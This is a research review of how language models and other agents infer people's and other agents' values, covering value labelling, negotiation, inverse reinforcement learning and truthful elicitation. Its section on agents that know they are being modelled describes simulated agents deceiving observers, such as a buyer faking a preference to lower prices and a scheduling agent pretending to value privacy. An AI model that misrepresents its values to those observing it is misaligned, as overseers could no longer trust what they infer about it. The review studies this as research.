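*Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) compared a general language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with a much smaller program trained only to label sentences with Schwartz's 19 narrower values. The small program had learned from about 45,000 labelled sentences, while the language model received only instructions and definitions. Both then labelled 14,569 English sentences. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it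 finds. A perfect score is 1.

| System | F1, averaged over the 19 values | F1, all labels together |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained program | 0.293 | 0.343 |
| Language model with definitions | 0.243 | 0.273 |
| Language model with definitions and a description of the circle | 0.240 | 0.264 |

The small program did better, as one would expect after so much training on similar sentences. Neither score is high, though newer language models may do better than this one from 2024. The task is hard because about half of the sentences express no value, and the rarest value, humility, appears in only 0.24 per cent of them. Yeste and Rosso also gave sentences the same label whether something fulfils a value or obstructs it, but an agent trying to predict the writer would need to know the difference.

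People disagree about which moral values a text expresses. According to *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), an earlier study found that language models label moral values better than people do, but that study's strict majority rule excluded the more ambiguous texts. *Beyond Human Judgment* keeps the disagreement and models it statistically.

A model may also respond to vocabulary instead of meaning. To guard against this, *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) instructs the language model that rates texts on the 19 values to ignore the names of values. For example, the sentence "This supports benevolence" should not count toward a text's benevolence rating unless the text recommends helping or caring for particular people.

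Researchers describe a person's values by combining the labels from many texts. *Whose Values?* (2025) cites a study in which researchers built value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments. They found that the less similar two users' values were, the more the users tended to disagree. This suggests that the profiles capture something real about the users, but it doesn't show how accurate any one profile is.

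*Value Faces* (2026) had 12 language models rate people's values from 245 conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, two models differed by 0.84 points. This doesn't measure accuracy, because the models may agree by making the same mistakes. The average also covers only about a third of the possible comparisons, presumably because the models could answer "no data" when a conversation contained no evidence about a value.

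*EAVIT* (2025) compares values identified from text with questionnaire answers, but it uses simulated people. GPT-4 received each person's questionnaire answers and wrote that person's views on 20 social topics. The comparison measures how well a program can recover values from text written to express them. Real people often write without trying to express their values.

### What Schwartz's circle adds

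Programs that label values usually treat each one as a separate yes-or-no question, ignoring how it relates to its neighbours and opposites on the circle of values. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), for instance, includes a map of the circle to help readers, but none of its models uses it.

Yeste and Rosso use the circle at the last step. Their small program first gives each value a probability. Normally, it would then keep every value whose probability is above a threshold. Instead, a second program, called a decoder, compares whole sets of labels by this score:

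*score = evidence for each value in the set + a bonus for each pair of neighbours − a penalty for each pair of opposites*

The evidence for a value is how far its log-odds, a rescaled form of its probability, exceed the threshold. The 19 values are evenly spaced around the circle. Values one or two steps apart count as neighbours, and those eight or nine steps apart count as opposites.

The penalty for a pair of opposites is 0.2. Suppose the evidence is 1.0 for power and 0.1 for universalism. The pair scores 1.0 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which is less than the 1.0 for power alone, so the decoder drops universalism. If the evidence for universalism were 0.5, the pair would score 1.3 and the decoder would keep both. The penalty has to be small because a text can express two conflicting values.

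The decoder changed the labels of only 2.45 per cent of sentences. Accuracy stayed about the same, partly because Yeste and Rosso chose settings to preserve it. The labels fit the circle better, with a measure of misfit falling from 0.563 to 0.548. Decoders based on a randomly reordered circle or on how often values occurred together in the training data made almost no difference.

The gain is modest, and the measure favours a decoder that follows Schwartz's circle because it is based on that circle. Nearly all of the gain comes from one of the measure's three parts, the correlation between how far apart two values are and how often the program confuses them. The share of wrong labels that lie opposite the correct ones hardly changed, falling from 50.9 to 50.7 per cent.

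The circle had little opportunity to help, since only 6 per cent of the test sentences express more than one value. It might help more in profiling a whole person, for whom many values matter at once, but Yeste and Rosso did not test this.

### Predicting a particular person's answers

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested whether a description of someone's values helps a model predict that person's judgements. Their method has three steps:

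1. A language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short description of values that would explain them.
2. A second model, Gemma 2 9B, reads this description and a new item, and gives a probability for each rating the person could choose.
3. The researchers compare these probabilities with the person's actual rating.

The study used six datasets of political opinions, moral judgements, offensive language and preferences between chatbot replies. It measured how much each kind of information reduced the prediction error, compared with a model given no information about the person. Suppose the error is 1.00 without any information, 0.80 with the past ratings and 0.85 with the description. The ratings reduce the error by 0.20 and the description reduces it by 0.15, so the description keeps 75 per cent of the useful information in the ratings.

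On the four largest datasets, descriptions written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70 per cent. In four of the five datasets with demographic details such as age and sex, the descriptions were more useful than those details. The exception was a US opinion survey, where political affiliation was a strong predictor.

The past ratings worked better than the descriptions, so the model did not need an explicit account of a person's values to make its best predictions. Descriptions have the advantage that people can read and correct them. But a description might improve predictions without being right about the person's values, for example by recording a habit such as rarely choosing extreme ratings.

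Many people could share the same description. When Sorensen and colleagues assigned everyone to one of two descriptions, the descriptions kept 60 per cent of the useful information in a dataset on toxic language and 51 per cent in the US survey. With eight descriptions, predictions in both datasets were about as good as with a separate description for each person. Moral judgements were harder to group.

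Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, used data from a long-running German household survey to predict how 500 people had answered 183 other questions. Across 60 combinations of models and settings, the best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, and the best correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.59. The questions were not specifically about values, so a model could do well using facts such as a person's age or income.

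Another way to test a model is to ask people whether it has understood them. *AI and My Values* (2026) and *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describe a study in which an AI system answered questions in the voice of each of 20 participants. The participants rated four versions of the answers without knowing which was which. One version was based on their past conversations with the AI, one on their scores on a Schwartz questionnaire, and one on the opposite of their values. The fourth was a random baseline.

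On personal questions, participants gave the version based on their conversations an average rating of 4.83 for being "like me", compared with 2.27 for the version with opposite values. The questionnaire version averaged 4.62, though it was based on only 19 numbers. Participants often found it unspecific, but its rating shows that a version based on a short list of explicit values can be rated almost as highly as one based on a record of someone's conversations.

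A high rating may not mean that the AI was accurate. Five participants preferred the AI's chart of their values to the one based on their own answers, and the researchers found that the AI changed how participants saw themselves. The AI's chart may have been more accurate than their own, or merely persuasive. Thirteen of the 20 participants finished the study believing that AI can understand human values.

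Predicting a software agent's values is harder when only its actions are available. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace (2025) gave each agent, based on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, one of four motivations and one of nine belief systems, and recorded over 1.5 million sequences of the agents' behaviour in simple grid worlds. Programs given these sequences identified the motivation 98 to 100 per cent of the time but the belief system only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing.

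### Working out another agent's priorities in a negotiation

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tested whether language-model agents learn each other's priorities while they bargain. Two agents negotiate a job offer or a supply contract with five issues, each with five possible outcomes. Each agent has a private table of the points it would get for each outcome. On one issue, both agents want the same outcome and only have to notice this. Agents from two model families negotiated 160 times, and the researchers compared each deal with all 3,125 possible ones.

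The agents reached a deal 96 per cent of the time, but on average they missed 20.5 per cent of the points they could have gained together. If they had picked at random from the deals both sides would accept, they would have missed 24.1 per cent. On the issue where they wanted the same thing, they failed to choose the best outcome in 76.6 per cent of deals, no better than random choice.

Li and colleagues then gave the transcripts to a language model and asked what the other side's top priority was. Sometimes the model had one negotiator's payoffs, and in other cases it played an outsider with its own payoffs.

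| Payoffs given to the model reading the transcript | Other side's top priority identified |
|---|---|
| Those of the negotiator | 51.2% |
| An outsider's, the same as the other side's | 66.6% |
| An outsider's, the reverse of the other side's | 51.6% |
| Guessing at random | 20% |

The two outsiders read the same conversation, so the 15-point gap comes from their own payoffs. The model partly assumes that other agents' values match its own, so it appears better at inferring those values when they do match. A Bayesian observer does not make this mistake unless its designer builds it into the prior, because the observer's own values do not appear in Bayes' rule.

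Other changes mattered less. Accuracy was 5.3 points higher when the other side's messages were assertive than when they were accommodating, and it was the same whether the other negotiator was described as senior or junior. The model's average confidence was nearly the same for correct answers (0.54) as for incorrect ones (0.52). These answers all came from one model, so other models may project less.

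The model was better at second-order questions. It correctly predicted what the other side believed about the model's priorities 72.5 per cent of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues explain this by saying that both agents draw on the conversation they can see, and neither has a separate model of what the other privately wants.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* distinguishes knowing what someone wants from knowing what they will do. Its small, 4-billion-parameter language model correctly inferred the other side's preferences 62 per cent of the time and predicted the other side's next move about 54 per cent. The researchers then tried to improve the model's results in four negotiation games by having it state what the other side wanted, choose a move and predict the reply.

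| Version | Average score in the four games |
|---|---|
| Small model | 0.454 |
| Small model told to state its guesses | 0.353 |
| Small model trained on examples of moves | 0.500 |
| Small model trained on examples of moves and guesses | 0.546 |
| GPT-5.2, which wrote the examples with guesses | 0.567 |

Training the model to reason about the other side improved its performance, although just telling it to do so made it worse. More than half of the extra gain from training on guesses came from one game, in which players haggle over the price of second-hand goods. Trained versions that better predicted the other side's moves also tended to score higher, while accuracy about preferences made little difference.

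These results are evidence against the strongest form of the view. The trained model writes down an explicit guess about what the other side wants before each move, and learning to do this made it negotiate better, although it does not have a formula for the other side's values.

Both studies also test only preferences about goods or contract terms, and the same preference can come from different values. An agent that correctly infers that someone cares most about holidays may be unable to predict what that person will want in a different negotiation.

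### Combining a language model with explicit numbers

Some designers keep an explicit model of values and use a language model for the parts that are hard to write by hand. In *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations*, the language model suggests actions and a formula chooses between them. The value part of the formula is a weighted sum over Schwartz's ten values, like the score that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use. A penalty factor lowers this sum for actions that violate core values, such as greedy actions. The paper describes the values as a circle, but the formula does not account for which values conflict.

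The design also uses Bayesian inference to estimate other characters' weights from their actions. Comparing characters with and without these parts is suggested as future research, so it is not yet known whether the weights improve on the language model alone.

*MIND* (2026) tests a system for planning group trips, in which agents infer hidden intentions from what others say and represent part of each participant's state as a number called willingness. It reports that this leads to better compromises than a standard debate between language models and better protects the people with the most at stake. Some of the evidence comes from another language model, which judged the conversations to be more rational and persuasive. Willingness doesn't explain why someone wants a particular trip, so it isn't a value.

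*MultiMind* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar combination in the party game One Night Ultimate Werewolf. Its agent keeps a table of how strongly each player suspects every other player, and searches for statements that will make the others suspect it less. The agent played better than earlier agents in tests with programs and people. The table contains second-order beliefs instead of values, but the result shows that explicit numbers can help a language model reason about other agents.

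The best evidence so far for combining an explicit account of values with a language model comes from Sorensen and colleagues. They described values in words, and these descriptions improved predictions of real people's judgements, but they did not test the descriptions in an interaction.

### Knowing when to consider another's mind

Many tests of theory of mind in language models are based on a story about two children. Sally sees a ball in one place and leaves, and Anne moves it. The model has to say where Sally will look for the ball. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) object that such a question already prompts the model to think about Sally's beliefs. In real life, an agent has to decide whether anyone's mental states matter, and how many levels of "she thinks that he thinks" to consider, before it can reason about them.

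An agent can fail by modelling other minds when it has no need to, by not modelling them when it should, or by modelling them incorrectly. Too little modelling can leave it open to deception, while too much takes time and effort and can make a cooperative partner seem hostile.

To support their objection, Wagner and colleagues asked models which order of theory of mind each question in two difficult sets required. GPT-3.5 Turbo struggled, but GPT-4o mini did well and GPT-4o was almost perfect. The questions make the required order obvious, so these tests mainly measure reasoning.

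The paper is about beliefs, but the objection also applies to values. Asking a model which value a text expresses already gives away that values matter. A scheduling assistant asked for a full calendar gets no such hint and has to recognize on its own that the request raises a privacy question.

Researchers have tried to include this step in newer tests. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) created 590 scenes in simulated homes for *MindPower*. In one type of scene, a person comes back to look for something that is no longer where they left it. A robot has to work out what the person wants and what they wrongly believe, and then decide how to help. People did better than every model tested. GPT-4o chose the right actions 2.91 per cent of the time, and a model trained for the task scored about 12 percentage points higher.

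GPT-4o scored 2.91 per cent when instructed to describe the person's beliefs, desires and intentions before acting, which restores the hint that Wagner and colleagues criticise. Without those instructions, it scored 0.82 per cent. Both scores are very low, so the missing hint explains only a small part of the difficulty. The scenes also all involve someone who needs help, so the test can't show whether a model considers other minds when it has no need to. GPT-4o is an old model, and its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

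*Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) gives clearer evidence that models often fail to use an ability they have. It compares language-model agents that explicitly infer how competent and cooperative their partners are with agents left to infer these traits implicitly. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, explicit inference raised the F1 score for judging cooperativeness from 0.43 to 0.73. In a second game, it raised the score for making the best choice from 0.20 to 0.75. The study tested traits rather than values, but an agent that can describe a partner's values when asked may similarly ignore them when it acts.

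### Why a test of an agent's own values is not enough

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures the values that agents show in their own actions. It has 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments. Each task sets two values against each other and has a reference solution for each value. A language model compares the agent's actions with these solutions and scores how far the agent acted on each value. Dong and colleagues use these scores to work out which values the agent puts first.

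Suppose a scheduling agent shares its client's full calendar to save time. A test that scored this choice would rate the agent high on speed and low on privacy, but it would not show whether the agent could predict that another agent that values privacy would refuse to do the same. To find that out, researchers would have to change the other agent's values, keep the scheduling agent the same, and check whether its predictions changed correctly. The scheduling agent might pass this second test and still share the calendar, since an agent can understand a value and act against it.

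A single score is a limited measure even of an agent's own values. Dong and colleagues found that the same language model can show different values when it answers multiple-choice questions than when it acts as an agent. The software that connects the model to its tools also affects the values it shows. An observer who knows which model an agent uses therefore cannot simply look up the agent's values.

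The 14 models in the study had similar priorities. On one list of everyday values, for example, privacy was among the bottom two for all of them. If models also tend to project their own priorities onto others, as they did in Li and colleagues' experiment, they should predict one another more easily than they predict people who care a lot about privacy. A test in which language models predict only each other could therefore overstate how well they understand values.

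## Whether an agent's values can be recovered from what it does and says

On the simulated Shanghai roads, a program misjudged how much one driver cared about fuel, comfort and time, but the error did not change the routes it predicted. Errors like this are hard to avoid because behaviour depends on beliefs and ways of choosing as well as on values.

### Several explanations for one choice

In an example from de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), a shopper called Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can holds tuna. This is a case of underdetermination, in which several combinations of values, beliefs and ways of choosing fit the same behaviour.

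An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies can conclude that he probably took them by mistake. Seeing Ben in a different situation can also help. If he reads a clear label and still takes the anchovies, a mistaken belief is unlikely to be the explanation.

Researchers can also assume that they know either an agent's rewards or its beliefs, and estimate the other from its behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. With some further restrictions, they could estimate what servers believed about the effect of serving in each direction. To estimate rewards instead, researchers usually assume that people's beliefs are correct.

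Even then, behaviour alone does not determine the reward function. Suppose a person faces 10 situations with three options each. The reward function contains 30 numbers, one for each option in each situation, but the person's choices provide only 20 independent numbers, because the frequencies of the three options in each situation add up to 1. The researcher has to fix the other 10, for example by setting the reward of one option in each situation to 0.

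### A maximiser and a minimiser that behave identically

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. They model the person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p(R)*, and has to infer both *p* and *R* from it.

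For any planner *p*, they define an opposite planner *−p*, which treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. If the opposite planner also has the opposite reward, the two changes cancel out:

*(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)*

A perfect maximiser of a reward therefore behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of its negative. In the scheduling example, the responder scores option A (the full calendar) at -0.40 and option B (free slots only) at 0.47, so it picks B, the higher score. A minimiser with the opposite values scores A at 0.40 and B at -0.47, so it also picks B, the lower score. The two would make the same choice from any other set of options, so varying the situation cannot tell them apart.

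Modeling choices as noisy does not solve the problem. In the logistic rule that the scheduling proposer used to learn about the responder, changing the sign of both the sensitivity and the scores leaves every probability the same. The proposer avoided this only by assuming that the sensitivity was positive, meaning that the responder tends to choose what it values.

Any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer can choose the planner freely. The same behaviour could come from a person who wants nothing and is simply built to act that way, or from one whose only desire is to do exactly what they do.

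Preferring the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, is not enough to identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs takes very little code, so the maximiser and the minimiser are about equally simple. The strange explanations are also simple, because a short program can construct them directly from the person's behaviour.

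They argue that a reasonable explanation would be longer than a description of behaviour alone, because it has to identify which choices were mistakes and how large they were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A program can describe this behaviour by reproducing the prices, but to describe values as well, it also has to specify how much of each price came from the irrelevant number.

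This last argument is not a proof. The shortest description of someone's behaviour may well refer to their real goals and biases, even if it is long. A similar argument would count against physics, since a "theory" could just list everything that has ever happened, yet physicists do well by looking for simple laws. But this objection does not help an observer tell the maximiser from the minimiser. Because they predict the same behaviour, no observation can change the odds between them, which depend entirely on what the observer assumed at the start.

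Both accounts of the responder imply that it will accept B and refuse A, so an agent that only wants to predict its behaviour can ignore the difference between them. The difference matters if the agent wants to give the responder what it values, because it should then give B under one account and A under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result showing that the loss can be large. If an agent knows nothing about how rational a person is, then whatever the agent does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some possible reward function.

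Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which rewards are likely. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants. One such assumption might be that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the possibility that they always act to get as little of it as possible.

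Assumptions can also mislead. Many methods treat mistakes as random, but people repeat some mistakes, so someone who always leaves too late for the train will seem to want to miss it. An observer can reduce this error by estimating particular biases together with the person's preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite programs that do this for short-sighted planning. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses how much ambiguity remains under each of the most common models of choice, and how far real behaviour can depart from a model before the conclusions about rewards become wrong. The observer still has to choose a model, and the person's behaviour cannot fully justify that choice.

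### Values that people never get to show

An observer could correctly understand everything a person has done and still not know many of the person's values, because the person has never had a reason to act on them. De Font-Reaulx, for example, would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. He calls the task of predicting such values the value generalisation problem.

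Statistics about other people can sometimes help infer a person's values. Spotify can recommend a band someone has never heard based on what people with similar tastes enjoy. This works less well when a situation is very personal, and not at all when nothing like it has happened before.

De Font-Reaulx points out that people work out what others value all the time. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. He argues that a program could likewise infer values from other values, as well as from behaviour, because people value many things for their expected effects on other things they value.

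Let *r(o)* be the value that an outcome *o* has for its own sake, and let *x₁* to *xₙ* be the other outcomes it affects. The total value of *o* is

*V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)*

The impact of *o* on another outcome *x* is the difference that *o* makes to expected value:

*Impact(o, x) = [V(x) × P(x | o) + V(not x) × P(not x | o)] − [V(x) × P(x | not o) + V(not x) × P(not x | not o)]*

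The probabilities are the person's own. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who is considering a flu vaccine. Suppose that having flu is worth -10 to her and not having it is worth 0. She believes that vaccination would cut her risk from 0.4 to 0.1, and she attaches no value to vaccination for its own sake. Being vaccinated is then worth

*(−10 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9) − (−10 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6) = −1 + 4 = +3*

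If her beliefs were different, the same dislike of flu would give vaccination a different value.

| What Miriam believes | Risk if vaccinated | Risk if not vaccinated | Value of being vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine works | 0.1 | 0.4 | +3 |
| The vaccine has no effect | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The vaccine makes flu more likely | 0.5 | 0.4 | -1 |
| She is already immune | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities must describe what Miriam thinks vaccination would cause. If doctors vaccinate the frailest people first, she may expect flu to be more common among vaccinated people and still believe the vaccine would protect her. De Font-Reaulx notes that a full version of the formula has to make this distinction.

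A program using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might infer from Miriam's flu vaccination that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It might then predict that she would want another dose after she had become immune. A program that correctly modeled her goal of avoiding flu would not make this mistake, and it could also predict that she would value other ways of avoiding it.

However, the method needs Miriam's beliefs, which are often as hard to observe as her values. If the program observes only that she gets vaccinated, it cannot infer how much she dislikes flu. A value of +3 could also come from someone who rates flu at -30 and thinks the vaccine cuts the risk by only 0.1. Or Miriam might not mind flu at all but want to protect a frail relative.

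The program also needs some basic values to start from. It can infer that Miriam wants the vaccine from her wish to avoid flu, but it cannot use the formula to find *r(o)*, the part of an outcome's value that depends on nothing else. De Font-Reaulx includes the preservation of the tiger among the things people care about. If someone wants tigers to survive for no further reason, the program has to learn this value separately. The method therefore works best if people have a few basic values from which most of the others follow. De Font-Reaulx supports this picture with neuroscience findings that the brain calculates expected value, but he does not test whether a program can predict people's unseen values this way.

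Questions can supply some of the missing information. De Font-Reaulx quotes the philosopher David Hume, who imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy. Asked why, he says illness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. A few such questions reveal a basic value and the beliefs that connect it to the man's behaviour.

Values that depend on false beliefs pose a further difficulty. If someone values smoking only because they think it is harmless, a program can correctly infer that they want to smoke and that they would not want to if they knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should act on the person's current preference or the one they would have if they knew the facts.

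### Compromises and changes over time

An observer may also see a person at an unusual moment, such as when someone who cares about the environment drives to work because of a storm. A longer record will usually show that the drive was an exception.

In a harder case from Tzeng and Dignum, a parent who cares about the environment could take the children to school by bike, but would then be late for a meeting at work. Being late could make the parent less motivated to support an environmental policy at the company, and that policy might do far more good than one car journey does harm. If the parent drives for this reason, the drive serves the value it seems to violate. An observer could not learn this by watching more school runs, but might learn it by asking the parent. An observer also has to ask what people mean by their values, as the disagreement over the polluting factory shows.

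A longer record also has a disadvantage, because people's values change. Suppose someone cycled to work on 80 per cent of days last year but on only 20 per cent this month. The person may now care less about the environment, or the weather may have been bad. An observer that gives recent choices more weight will notice real changes in values sooner, but will also mistake more temporary compromises for changes. Information about the weather would help, but only if the observer knows that weather affects whether the person cycles.

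### When stated values and choices disagree

Asking people what they value does not always help to predict their choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave people and ten language models a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, then asked what they would do in over 100 everyday dilemmas based on Reddit posts. Each dilemma offered four actions, each representing a different value. The correlation between the values in the questionnaire and those in the choices was 0.41 for the 47 people who passed the attention checks and 0.32 for the models.

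These figures are rough because each correlation compares scores on only ten values. Some of the gap is probably noise, since people who saw the same dilemma again with the options reordered gave the same answer only 69 per cent of the time. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so the study compared two kinds of answer and did not observe real-life behaviour.

How well a model's stated values match its choices also depends on how the questions are asked. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 language models, once from abstract comparisons between values and once from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B always had to pick a side, its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers left those answers out, the correlation rose to about 0.7.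 With this method, the two rankings also tended to match better in more capable models.

An observer therefore learns more from abstract questions if the agent can answer without stating a preference. But when Mahajan and colleagues also allowed such answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few definite choices remained. Such models may have no complete ranking of the 16 values for an observer to discover.

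Other studies also find that context strongly affects language models' choices. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) tested four models and found that a small change in prompt format could often reverse a choice. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared six models' stated values with the actions they selected and found large differences, which varied by value, culture and topic.

Liscio and colleagues recommend combining people's stated reasons with their actions to infer their values, but for language models, stated reasons seem to be weaker evidence. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared the values that models stated with the dialogue they then wrote across 4,941 scenarios. The two often did not match, even when the models first reasoned explicitly about their values. An observer that wants to know how a software agent will treat privacy should therefore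 check what it does with private information in several settings rather than rely on its explanation.

### Agents that know someone is modelling them

So far, the observed agent has not tried to mislead anyone. An agent that knows how others will use its choices may choose differently, as the scheduling responder did when it pretended to care more about privacy than it did.

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, study this question with a simulated buyer and seller. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller sees the choice, estimates how much the buyer likes each fruit, and sets prices for a second round. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the distances to the fruits and their prices.

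Suppose that the buyer values the apple at 1 and the orange at 9, and that the apple is 2 steps away and the orange 8. Each step costs 1. If the buyer always makes the best immediate choice, it walks to the orange. The seller infers that the orange must be worth at least 8 to it and charges about 8. A buyer that foresees this can take the apple instead. The seller then knows only that the apple seems to be worth at least 2, and its best price for each fruit is about 5. (This version leaves out the randomness that Alon and colleagues include in the buyer's choices.)

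| First choice | Gain in the first round | Price of the orange | Gain from buying the orange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 9 − 8 = 1 | 8 | 9 − 8 = 1 | 2 |
| Apple | 1 − 2 = -1 | 5 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 3 |

The buyer gives up 2 in the first round and gains 3 in the second. It deceives the seller without being programmed to, because it maximises its own reward and has a model of how the seller draws conclusions.

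A seller that expects this trick becomes sceptical. When one fruit is very close, the seller ignores the buyer's choice to take it. It still pays attention when the buyer walks to the more distant fruit, because a buyer would do that only if it liked the fruit a lot. Alon and colleagues then gave the buyer a model of the sceptical seller, but this buyer could gain little from further tricks. Scepticism limits the deception, but the seller still does not find out what the buyer wants.

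In the simulations in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly sceptical agents lost rewards because they wrongly believed that a sincere partner was trying to trick them. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes a defence for an observer that cannot reason as deeply as the deceiver. The observer watches for behaviour that does not fit the kinds of partner it expects.

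People also adapt their behaviour to programs that learn from it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people use a music player and gave them different descriptions of how it learned their tastes. People who thought it learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who thought it learned mainly from how long they listened. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapt their behaviour to such programs in everyday life. Some ignore songs they like to avoid getting too many similar ones.

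Most of these listeners were probably trying to get better recommendations, and Cen and colleagues describe their behaviour as a way of helping the program learn. But a program that assumes listeners dislike every song they ignore will misjudge their tastes. People can even have a reason to mislead an agent that works for them. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) analyse learning agents that play repeated games, such as auctions, for their users. They show that users can generally gain by giving their own agents false information about what they want.

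### Making honest answers worthwhile

An observer can try to ask questions that give people no reason to lie. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) shows why this is difficult when each question depends on the last answer. Suppose Alice wants to know how Bob feels about risk. She offers him a choice between a coin toss for a dollar and a small sure payment, and raises the payment until he prefers it. Then she stops and pays him according to one of his answers, picked at random.

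Suppose Bob truly values the coin toss at 50 cents. If he stops Alice there, he gets something worth 50 cents whichever answer she picks. If he holds out for more, he has some chance of a larger payment and otherwise gets the coin toss. For example, if he stops at 75 cents and has a one-in-four chance of receiving that payment, he gets about 56 cents in value on average.

If Alice knows that Bob reasons this way, she can infer from his answer of 75 cents that his true value is 50. But an honest person who valued the coin toss at 75 cents would give the same answer, so her conclusion depends on an assumption about how Bob chooses. Echenique and Prasad describe a payment scheme that removes the reason to hold out and still lets Alice find Bob's true value with few questions. In more general settings, methods that encourage honest answers can require an enormous number of questions.

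Learning from a group is harder still. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers systems that learn from people's comparisons of possible behaviours. It shows that a single person who misreports can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. The person gains influence over everything else by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody cares about. But with *k* people, any method under which nobody can ever gain by lying may achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit. In the worst case, it has to follow one person's wishes or choose between two fixed options.

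The median avoids this problem in some settings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains that if people rate something on a scale and each wants the group's rating to be close to their own, nobody can move the median closer to their true rating by misreporting it. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same idea to build a method that leaves people little to gain from lying. It works if the system can adjust each relevant feature of its behaviour independently and has enough data from each person.

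A median doesn't help when one agent bargains with another, because there is only one report. The proposer can instead look for choices that would lose the responder a lot if it were misreporting its values. To keep up its pretence about privacy, the scheduling responder would have to refuse option C, one week's calendar, which is worth only 0.03 to it. It would lose so little by refusing that the proposer would learn almost nothing. If the responder turned down something worth much more to an agent with its suspected true weights, the proposer would have better reason to believe it.

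## Whether modelling others' values improves interaction

In a scheduling negotiation, the agent making offers can correctly estimate how much weight the other agent gives each consideration and still gain nothing if the estimate never changes its offers. Few researchers have tested whether such estimates improve outcomes. Most of the relevant experiments vary a related factor, such as how agents justify themselves or whether they model each other's beliefs.

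### Justifying an action to someone with other values

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, simulated a pandemic in which agents justify wearing or not wearing a mask. In their example, Bella comes to the office without a mask because the office is safe and because masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice cares about health, so the first reason is enough, and Bella keeps her skin condition to herself. Exanna, their design for such agents, makes the same kind of choice:

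1. The agent finds the if-then rules that fit its situation and recommend what it did, such as "no infection risk and a colleague present, so no mask".
2. It collects the facts in those rules.
3. It deletes every private fact that bears on neither its own values nor the observer's.
4. It sends the rest to the observer.

The simulation treats a dislike of masks as a preference, whatever the reason, and counts acting on one's preferences as freedom. Two agents who both care about health therefore leave preferences out of their justifications, and two who both care about freedom leave out the infection risk. The observer adds what it learns to its beliefs and accepts the justification if it would have done the same in the actor's place.

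Each society had 200 agents, half of whom cared only about health and half only about freedom. The agents moved between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital for 30,000 steps. Tzeng and colleagues ran each society ten times. Agents in one comparison society shared everything they knew, while those in the other shared their complete decision rules.

| Measure | Share everything | Share decision rules | Exanna |
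|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict resolution (justifications accepted) | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Social experience (total payoff, from -3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Privacy (private facts held back) | 0% | Almost 0% | 25% |
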